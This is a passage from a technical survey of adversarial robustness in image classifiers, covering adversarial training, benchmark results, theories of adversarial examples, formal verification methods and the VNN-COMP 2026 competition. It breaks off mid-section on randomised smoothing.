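Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, write this as a min–max problem:

min_θ E[ max_(‖r‖ ≤ ε) J(x + r, y; θ) ],

where θ stands for the weights and E for the average over training images x and their correct classes y. The inner part is a fixed-budget attack. For each batch of images, PGD searches for damaging changes while the weights stay fixed. The weights then take a step that lowers the loss on the altered images, and the next attack faces the updated network.

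In the linear cat-and-dog example, an exact formula gives the worst change, which flips the answer. Training can prevent this error by raising the margin or reducing the total size of the weights. In a deep network, PGD only approximates the worst change, so errors that it misses during training can remain.

The attack adds a lot of computation to training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A single-step attack takes much less, but the network may learn to resist only that attack and then fail against PGD, a problem known as catastrophic overfitting. Even with a multi-step attack, robust accuracy on the test set can start to fall while the training loss is still improving. According to Huang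 and colleagues, the most effective remedy so far is to train on large numbers of artificial images from a diffusion model.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table shows accuracy on unaltered images and under AutoAttack. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The first three rows come from an early copy of the RobustBench leaderboard. The last two show the highest-ranked models in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 survey of the leaderboard.

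| Model | Test | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues (2018) | CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Leaderboard's best in late 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| MeanSparse Swin-L | ImageNet | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The MeanSparse method modifies a network after training. Under attack, each of the two MeanSparse models still misclassifies about a fifth of the images it otherwise gets right.

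Sources disagree slightly about which CIFAR-10 model leads. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first, with the same architecture and a robust accuracy of 74%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.0% from its own AutoAttack run, outside the RobustBench leaderboard, and 95.8% on unaltered images. These robust accuracies are within about a percentage point of one another. The leaderboard's newest models date from 2024, so it may not include the best current work.

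### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report accuracy on unaltered images, but not what the same network would have achieved with ordinary training. Bunzel made this comparison for 184 of the 186 models he took from RobustBench. On average, the robust model was less accurate by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet at the budgets above, and by 17.5 on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a weaker requirement, the gap was only 3.5 points. About half of these comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Exact matches alone give gaps of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 4.0 on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget.

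A buyer choosing between products may care more about the best ordinary model of any kind. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model is 99.5% accurate and the leading robust model is 93.6% accurate, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered images. On ImageNet, the best ordinary models reach 91.0%, 12.2 points above the leading robust model. Differences in architecture and training data account for some of these gaps.

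Researchers disagree about whether making a model robust must reduce its accuracy. Bunzel cites both a theoretical argument that it must and later work claiming that robustness and accuracy can be reconciled. Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that a shortage of training images causes much of the loss, at least for vision transformers, which need a lot of data. When they trained one only on CIFAR-10's own images, it classified 77.2% of unaltered images correctly and 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack. When 90% of the training images were generated, the same architecture scored 94.4% and 73.8%.

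Trainers can also choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up. The training method TRADES adds a penalty when a network's predictions on an image and its altered copy differ, and a number β sets the penalty's weight. In Wu and colleagues' tests, raising β from 2 to 6 reduced ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% when β was 3 and fell to 70.7% when it was 6, so giving up more ordinary accuracy did not always make the model more robust.

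### A forecast of where progress will stop

Bartoldson and colleagues used scaling laws to estimate how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted the loss to a formula of the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A, B, E and the two exponents are constants to be fitted, and this β is unrelated to the one in TRADES. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E remains however large they become. To account for image quality, the fit lets B and E fall as the generated images become more realistic.

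The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 will rise slowly and level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. The study's best model used a little over 10^21, roughly a billionth as many.

They also ran a small study with people, using images that AutoAttack had altered to fool that model. They estimated that about 10% of the altered images no longer fit their original labels, so human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Fort made a similar point with his pictures of a house and the sea. If they are right, a leaderboard score of 100% is the wrong target, because a model would have to keep labels that people would change.

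Later results fit the forecast of slow growth, as the best robust accuracy has risen by little more than one point since the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues reported. But 75% is too far below 90% to show whether a ceiling exists there, and a better training method could change the forecast's constants. The human accuracy figure also depends on the attacks used in the experiment. AutoAttack searched for changes that fool a network, so a search for changes that fool people might lower human accuracy further. Attacks on a less robust network might produce fewer images that people misread.

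*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* also found diminishing returns from scale. Ten times as much data reduced the attack success rate by about 3.2% on average, and a tenfold larger model reduced it by about 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than models trained on far more images that were selected less carefully.

### Many small effects

Goodfellow and colleagues explain these errors as the sum of many tiny changes. This fits the success of their one-step attack, which relies on the gradient staying a useful guide across the whole allowed perturbation. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* casts doubt on the assumption that networks behave almost linearly.

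Paiton and colleagues provide further evidence against linearity as the cause of nearby errors. They measured how sharply the boundary bends near CIFAR-10 images and found that adversarial training makes it both flatter and farther away. If near-linearity were the problem, flatter boundaries should have been closer. The linear formula for the distance, |f(x)|/‖w‖, suggests instead that errors lie close because the score is steep relative to the margin. But it does not explain why ordinary training makes scores so steep in directions that people barely notice.

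### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues proposed a reason why errors lie so close in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Images contain faint patterns that predict the class, even on new images, but a small perturbation can reverse these patterns. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, so a network learns the faint ones along with the shapes that people use.

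"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether the small perturbations that fool a network contain patterns that predict the class. The paper took training images, altered each one slightly so that a network assigned it to a different class, and changed its label to that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looked full of mistakes, such as a clear picture of a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images alone did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If the new classes are random, the visible objects give no help with the labels, so the network must have learned predictive patterns from the perturbations.

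The explanation accounts for two other findings. Networks trained on separate data can share adversarial examples, as Szegedy and colleagues found, because they learn the same fragile patterns. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images because it discourages the use of patterns that help classify them. But the experiment shows only that some perturbations contain predictive patterns. Others may work only because of quirks in a particular network, and the relabelling test cannot measure how common these are.

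Robust models can classify some images differently from people, although the two should largely agree if adversarial training removed the fragile patterns and left the ones that people use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,008 pictures from an image generator, each optimised so that two robust ImageNet models preferred different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten judgments per picture. The four models used to make the pictures matched an individual person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

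The models' average of about 50% follows from the design, because each picture sets two models' answers against each other and exactly one matches the person's choice. The result does show that none of the four models was clearly closer to people than the others. Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, give a better measure of the gap between models and people. They agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These models share some of what people use to recognise objects, but robustness to small perturbations has not made them classify pictures as people do.

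### Interference between features

A related explanation is that small effects also add up inside the network. A layer with 1,000 outputs may represent many more than 1,000 features, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, and changing one feature slightly changes others. Suppose 200 features unrelated to dogs each overlap with the "dog" direction by 0.05. Raising each of them by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.0 to "dog", although the image contains nothing new that resembles a dog.

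Huang and colleagues, building on a 2025 analysis by Gorton and Lewis, found indirect support for the interference explanation. Training a classifier with diffusion models' images and internal representations made its features easier to separate and improved its robustness, as the explanation predicts. But the training also changed other properties, so the result does not establish that less interference caused the improvement.

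### Geometry in many dimensions

Other explanations attribute the closeness of errors to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where few points can be far from an error. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) studied an artificial problem in which a network has to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. Even if the network is wrong on only a tiny part of a sphere, most points on that sphere are close to an error.

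The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. For a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, suppose the network is wrong on 0.1% of the surface. The average distance to the nearest error is greatest if the errors form a single round cap, and even then it is only about

3.09 / √3,072 = 0.056,

where 3.09 is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed value exceeds 0.1% of the time. Two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. Reducing the error rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, increases the distance only to 0.077.

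Natural images are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the bound does not apply to them directly. The RobustBench results also show that ordinary error rates do not determine how close the errors are. The undefended network in the table is wrong on 5.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and the best robust network on 6.4%, but at 8/255 the undefended network's accuracy is zero and the robust network's is 75.3%. Geometry may limit how far away errors can be, but ordinary training leaves them much closer than necessary.

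Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, apply a geometric argument to trained networks. They consider all the inputs to which a network assigns one class with a probability above 0.9, whether or not a person would recognise them. To sample this region for "cat", they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is 90% sure that it sees a cat. They then measure how many dimensions the samples span with the participation ratio,

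d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one principal direction. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2, because one direction dominates. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the result was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. A second measure gave a lower bound of 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images.

Points tend to lie close to a region that extends in nearly every direction. In a simplified model, where the region is an ellipsoid and all values run from 0 to 1, each dimension the region lacks adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random point. The squared distance is about 500 for a low-dimensional region and about 50 for a full-dimensional one. Salvatore and colleagues predicted that networks with lower-dimensional regions would be more robust, and found this across 18 networks. Even the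 most robust networks had regions of far higher dimension than the set of natural images.

The simplified model explains the trend better than the size of the effect. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the length of the largest change allowed by the 8/255 limit. The sampling method may also inflate the dimension, because each sample starts as different noise and keeps much of it if a small change is enough to produce a confident classification. The correlation does not show whether a lower dimension makes a network robust or robust training reduces the dimension as a side effect.

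Paiton and colleagues instead examined the region around individual images. For each image, they found a series of directions that led to errors, all at right angles to one another and ordered by increasing distance to the boundary. On an undefended network, the perturbations became noticeable only after about the fiftieth direction, so an image has errors close to it in many directions. The training method affected the distances much more than the architecture or the accuracy did, which again suggests that dimension alone does not explain why errors lie so close.

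### Errors in random noise

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* links adversarial examples to the more familiar problem of errors on noisy images. If adding random noise to an image sometimes makes a classifier err, some misclassified input must lie near that image, and the error rate indicates how near.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ in every input value and the boundary is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the image has. If the boundary is a distance δ away, the error rate p is the probability that this part exceeds δ:

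p = Φ(−δ/σ), and so δ = −σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z. A standard normal value exceeds 2.33 about 1% of the time, so if noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 causes 1% errors, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23 away. The noise itself has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5, on a 32 by 32 colour image. The nearest error is 24 times closer than the typical noisy copy.

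| Error rate in noise (σ = 0.1) | Distance to the nearest error (ℓ2) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |

To withstand every change with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.5, a model would need an error rate below about one in 3.5 million. On this view, adversarial examples are the nearest of the errors that noise occasionally causes, and they need no separate explanation.

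Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST result is consistent with this. Their adversarial changes averaged 0.058 per value, or about 1.6 in length over the 784 values of a digit. If the boundary were flat and at that distance, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would cause an error about once in 10^59 tries, and they saw no errors.

The formula depends on the boundary being flat. The same error rate corresponds to a greater distance if the boundary curves around the image, and to a smaller distance if the region of errors bulges towards the image. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary bent in both directions at every point they measured, and bent more in undefended networks than in adversarially trained ones, so the value of 0.23 is an estimate. The formula also doesn't explain why the network makes errors in noise at all. The explanations based on features are attempts to explain this.

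### Strong systems have the same weakness

KataGo is a program that plays Go better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2023) trained a second program to play against a fixed copy of it. The second program lost to human amateurs but beat KataGo by steering games into positions that KataGo misjudged. In the best-known pattern, KataGo built a large ring of stones and defended it too late to prevent its capture. The rules of Go, rather than a norm, limit what the attacker can change, but the failure is similar, because KataGo is very strong on typical positions and made gross errors on positions that a search could find.

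*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) studied three defences for KataGo: training it on hand-made examples of the losing positions, alternating between training new attackers and retraining KataGo against them, and replacing its network with a vision transformer. New attackers still beat all three. As with images, training against known attacks helped against those attacks, but new searches still found other errors.

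Language models also make serious errors on inputs that someone has searched for, even when they handle ordinary requests well.

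## Proving that no change within a range alters the answer

The best CIFAR-10 models still classify about 75% of test images correctly after AutoAttack at 8/255, but a stronger attack might find errors on some of those images. Ruling this out takes a proof, which a program called a verifier looks for. It analyzes all permitted versions of an image at once, as a box in which each input value can lie anywhere between a lower and an upper limit.

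Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write the question as

h(x) > 0 for every x in the box,

where h(x) is the margin of the correct class. The verifier answers "true", "false" or "unknown". With "false" it normally supplies a counterexample, an input inside the box that the network gets wrong.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A program that ran the PGD attack and answered "true" whenever the attack failed would be complete but unsound, because the attack can miss a counterexample. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound, but it would never verify anything.

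### Interval bound propagation

The simplest sound method, interval bound propagation (IBP), carries the limits through the network one layer at a time. If the inputs to a weighted sum have lower limits l and upper limits u, the lower limit of the sum is

Σ_(w>0) w·l + Σ_(w<0) w·u + b,

where w stands for the weights and b for the constant. The upper limit swaps l and u. Many networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Its output never falls as its input rises, so the verifier simply applies it to both limits. The whole calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

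The limits from IBP are exact for a single weighted sum. For the linear cat-and-dog classifier, IBP and the formula ε‖w‖₁ both give 1.93 as the largest fall in the score. Over several layers the limits become too wide, because IBP treats values that depend on the same input as if they could vary independently.

A network with one input shows the problem. Let

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x),

and suppose that y is the margin, so the verifier has to show that y > 0 for every x from −0.5 to 0.5. ReLU(x + 1) lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 0.5. Intervals therefore give y ≥ 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which does not establish that y > 0, and the verifier must answer "unknown". But ReLU(x + 1) equals 0.5 only at x = −0.5, and ReLU(x) equals 0.5 only at x = 0.5. No input produces both, and the true minimum of y is 0.5.

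### Linear relaxation

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of the shared input by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of constants. A ReLU whose input is never negative is already a straight line, because its output equals its input. A ReLU whose input is never positive always gives zero. Only a ReLU whose input z can have either sign needs an approximation. If z ranges from a negative l to a positive u, then

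αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph.

In the example, x + 1 is always positive, so ReLU(x + 1) = x + 1. For ReLU(x), l is −0.5 and u is 0.5, which gives the upper line 0.5x + 0.25. Subtracting the largest possible value of ReLU(x) gives a lower bound on y:

y ≥ (x + 1) − (0.5x + 0.25) = 0.5x + 0.75.

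The right-hand side is smallest at x = −0.5, where it equals 0.5. The bound y ≥ 0.5 is exact and proves that y > 0.

The slope α affects the upper limit of y. Using the lower line for ReLU(x) gives y ≤ (1 − α)x + 1. With α = 0 the limit is 1.5, the same as with intervals, and with α = 1 it is 1, the true maximum. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a bad choice can make the verifier miss a proof but cannot make it prove something false.

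In a deep network, CROWN starts from the margin and works backwards through the layers, replacing each ReLU with a line that bounds it from above or below. It uses the lower line where the ReLU's output raises the margin and the upper line where the output reduces the margin. The result is a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the margin within the box, and the verifier can calculate the function's minimum there exactly.

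### Branch and bound

Straight-line bounds do not always give the exact minimum. If x can range from −2 to 1, both ReLUs in the example can have inputs of either sign. The true minimum of y is 0, but interval bounds give only y ≥ −1, and straight-line bounds with the best slope give only y ≥ −1/3.

Branch and bound divides the box and bounds each part separately. If the verifier splits the box at x = 0, ReLU(x) is zero in the left part, so y = ReLU(x + 1), which cannot be negative. In the right part, both ReLUs return their inputs unchanged, so y = 1. The smaller of the two bounds is 0, the true minimum. In the original box, from −0.5 to 0.5, the same split gives y = x + 1 ≥ 0.5 on the left and y = 1 on the right, which confirms the bound of 0.5.

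| Lower bound on y | x from −0.5 to 0.5 | x from −2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | −1 |
| Linear relaxation with the best slope | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| Linear relaxation after a split at x = 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| True minimum | 0.5 | 0 |

A verifier repeats the split on every part whose bound is still too low. It stops when it has proved the property on every part or found a counterexample. Dividing the range of each input works well when there are only a few inputs, but for an image with 3,072 inputs, halving every range once would create 2^3,072 parts. For images, verifiers usually split on a neuron instead, treating positive and negative inputs to it as separate cases, so they don't need to approximate the neuron's ReLU. The β-CROWN method adds the condition from each split to the bound calculation, which runs efficiently on a graphics processor.

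### Exact methods and their cost

Some verifiers describe the network exactly and pass the problem to a general-purpose solver. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats verification as a satisfiability problem. It checks whether any input in the box, together with a value for every neuron, satisfies the network's equations and produces a wrong answer.

Mixed-integer programming adds a variable a for each ReLU that can take only the values 0 (off) and 1 (on). The ReLU's output v then has to satisfy

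v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·a and v ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, these conditions force v = z, and if a = 0, they force v = 0. A solver that allows a to take any value between 0 and 1 gets the same upper line as CROWN, v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Tighter limits l and u help because they can show that a ReLU is always on or always off, in which case it doesn't need the variable a.

Given exact arithmetic and enough time, Reluplex, mixed-integer programming and full branch and bound can all determine whether any change within a range alters a ReLU network's answer. But the problem is NP-complete, and the number of cases can double with every ReLU whose state is undecided. Fifty such ReLUs allow up to 2^50, or about 10^15, combinations. Good bounds eliminate most of them early, so the leading tools now combine linear relaxation with branch and bound.

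These tools have become much better at verifying the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. Early attempts to verify their properties took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question, though faster hardware accounts for some of the gain.

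### VNN-COMP 2026

Those results come from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on this July's edition. Each question, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 groups, called benchmarks.

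A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, got nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and lost 150 for an incorrect result. Speed earned no extra points. The best tool on each benchmark scored 100 and the others scored in proportion, so the maximum total was 2,400. The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD, then CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching.

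| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner, which combines the CROWN methods with branch and bound, decided 94% of the instances. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), it had also come first the year before. Vibecheck was new, and its developers produced the code in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It received no penalties.

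On a benchmark of text classifiers, NeuralSAT solved 89% of the instances correctly but received 86 penalties, which reduced its score there to zero. Without them, it would have placed third overall. The organisers penalised missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so a penalty does not always mean a false proof.

α,β-CROWN decided every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. The next table gives its results on seven of them.

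| Benchmark | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 64 by 64 photographs | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 at 1/255 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Networks from certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
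| Traffic signs, networks with two-valued weights | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the network's size. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, and the vision transformers have fewer than 80,000. But some VGG-16 instances allow changes to only one pixel, while the transformer instances allow changes to every pixel and involve functions that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

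These figures don't measure the share of ordinary images that a verifier can handle, because the benchmarks' designers selected the instances. For CIFAR-100, they removed images that CROWN alone could verify. On the remaining images, SuperSimple found 33 counterexamples but no proofs, so all 127 of the winner's proofs relied on more than simple linear relaxation.

### Certified training

Certified training makes a network easier to verify. It lowers an upper bound on the loss over the whole box, usually one from IBP, whereas adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst input that an attack finds. IBP's bounds are loose on ordinary networks, but certified training adjusts the weights until the bounds become fairly tight. This also restricts what the network can learn, which reduces its accuracy on unperturbed inputs. MTL-IBP lessens this drop by training on a weighted average of the adversarial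 loss and the IBP bound.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used MTL-IBP to train six networks for the competition. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Test and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
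| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is 35.49%, and the same model gets 57.19% on unaltered images. The leading adversarially trained model on RobustBench gets 75.3% under AutoAttack and 93.6% on unaltered images. A developer who requires proofs therefore gives up a great deal of accuracy.

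The low figure at 8/255 is mostly due to the network's own errors, and loose bounds explain little of it. If the verifier decided every image that did not time out, the network's true robust accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83%, and the network misclassifies nearly all the other images somewhere within the perturbation budget.

At 2/255, the timeouts matter much more because they leave unclear whether the standard or the wide network is more robust. The standard network's certified accuracy is almost 6 percentage points higher, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 66.04% to 72.62%, and the wide network's could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. Settling this could take a lot more computing time. The timeouts on all six networks would already have taken about 35 days if one machine had run them in sequence.

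### Bugs in verifiers

A program can contain a mistake even if the method it implements is sound. If a verifier reports a proof and nobody can find a counterexample, users have no easy way to check the result. Zhou and colleagues therefore built test cases with known answers.

Zhou and colleagues trained small networks to misclassify certain preselected points near the edges of the boxes and to withstand PGD everywhere else. They kept a point only if AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each both failed to find it. The resulting benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, mixed with ordinary instances so that developers cannot assume that every property is false. On the two networks they examined, a typical counterexample was less than 0.001 from an input that the network classified correctly, so the regions of error were very small.

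The tests revealed false proofs by α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, another verifier. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its average. Both used a software library that calculated bounds as if the windows never overlapped, so when they did, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. Comparing the two tools might not have exposed the error, because they shared it. The library's developers have since fixed the error. On most of the other networks, no verifier gave a false proof.

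The hidden counterexamples are now easier to find. On the 60 SoundnessBench instances in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39.

In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, but they remain unconfirmed. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the same instances. ACT received full points because nobody submitted a valid counterexample. However, it received ten penalties on other benchmarks, and a similar result from 2023, in which Marabou reported a proof for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, turned out to be unsound. ACT's transformer proofs may still be correct, but the competition results cannot confirm this, because the benchmark's designers had already removed images on which PGD found an error.

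Verifiers could instead write each proof in a form that a separate, simpler program can check. Some can already do this, and Ladner and colleagues name it as a long-term goal for the competition.

### The model and the program that runs it

Even a correct proof usually applies to a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers round after each operation, so the result depends on the precision and the order of the steps. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, because the computer cannot represent 2^24 + 1 and rounds it down to 2^24. In 64-bit arithmetic, it gives 1. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives the correct answer at either precision.

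In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never falls as x rises, but rounding can also make it fall. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 32-bit version returns 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger x.

Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network computed in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the program in use. They proved that the bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) contain the program's output if IBP performs the same operations in the same order and at the same precision as the program. If the program's order can vary, as it often does on parallel hardware, IBP may miss possible outputs.

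To test existing verifiers, they added neurons to an MNIST network. These neurons calculate sums like the one above and change the network's answers depending on the result. One such network was 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% accurate at the other. Another, running on a graphics processor, was 98.11% accurate when it processed images in batches of ten and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time.

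They ran ten verifier set-ups on these networks. All ten missed the backdoor that depended on precision and the hardest of the three that depended on the order of operations. That last backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments tested, but the other four did. An attacker who knew how the software would run built these networks. In an ordinary network, rounding typically shifts the logits only slightly, so it is most likely to matter where the proven margin is close to zero. Even so, Manino and colleagues consider rounding differences large enough to invalidate many existing proofs.

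A developer can reduce the risk by requiring the proven margin to exceed the largest possible rounding error, or by fixing the hardware, precision and order of operations and verifying that exact set-up. Verifying the program's code directly is not yet practical. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small programs, ranging from single functions to whole networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%.

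### Counterexamples close to the boundary

Rounding also makes some counterexamples ambiguous. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the property's limits by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could be right under the rules.

Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to lie exactly within the permitted box. The organisers then run the input through the network in a fixed software environment. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and refutes any proof another tool reported. If the output comes within 0.0001 of breaking the property, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but the organisers cannot use the result to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

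Suppose a tool calculates a margin of −0.00002 for an input and reports an error, while the organisers' run gives +0.00003. Both that tool and one that reported a proof keep their points. The rule makes verdicts reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers' run also involves rounding. A product running on other hardware might still give a different answer for the same input.

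### What a local proof leaves out

The certified accuracy of 35.49% describes proofs around 3,549 particular test images. A new photograph needs its own proof, and every image needs a new one if the developer retrains the network. Verifiers can prove properties that cover a whole range of situations when a network has few inputs, as with ACAS Xu, but they cannot examine every possible photograph.

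A proof also covers only the changes in its box. A proof for changes of up to 8/255 per value does not cover a sticker or a shift of one pixel. Verifiers can handle some other changes if someone describes them mathematically. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a network slants handwritten digits before passing them to the classifier, and the verifier checks a range of slants. Another benchmark covers only tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

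Text is harder to describe as a box. In the competition's text benchmark, the designers converted several paraphrases of a sentence into lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around them. A new paraphrase may fall outside that box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any real sentence. For larger networks or other kinds of guarantee, testers can use randomised smoothing, which uses random samples to certify a distance, with a small chance of error.

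A proof that the answer stays the same does not show that the answer is right. Certified accuracy can be measured only on labeled images, but a system in use receives unlabeled ones. If the network mistakes a dog for a cat, a verifier may prove that it makes the same mistake on every image in the box. A classifier that always answers "cat" would pass this test on every image, but it would be right on only 10% of CIFAR-10.

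## Using random samples to certify a radius or estimate a failure rate

A verifier needs a network's equations, and its computation can grow very rapidly with the network's size. Sampling methods only run the model many times on random inputs and count how often it gives each answer, so they also work on networks too large to verify. But their results hold with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, rather than with certainty.

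### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a new classifier g that takes a vote. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, adds different random noise to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. In symbols,

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest,

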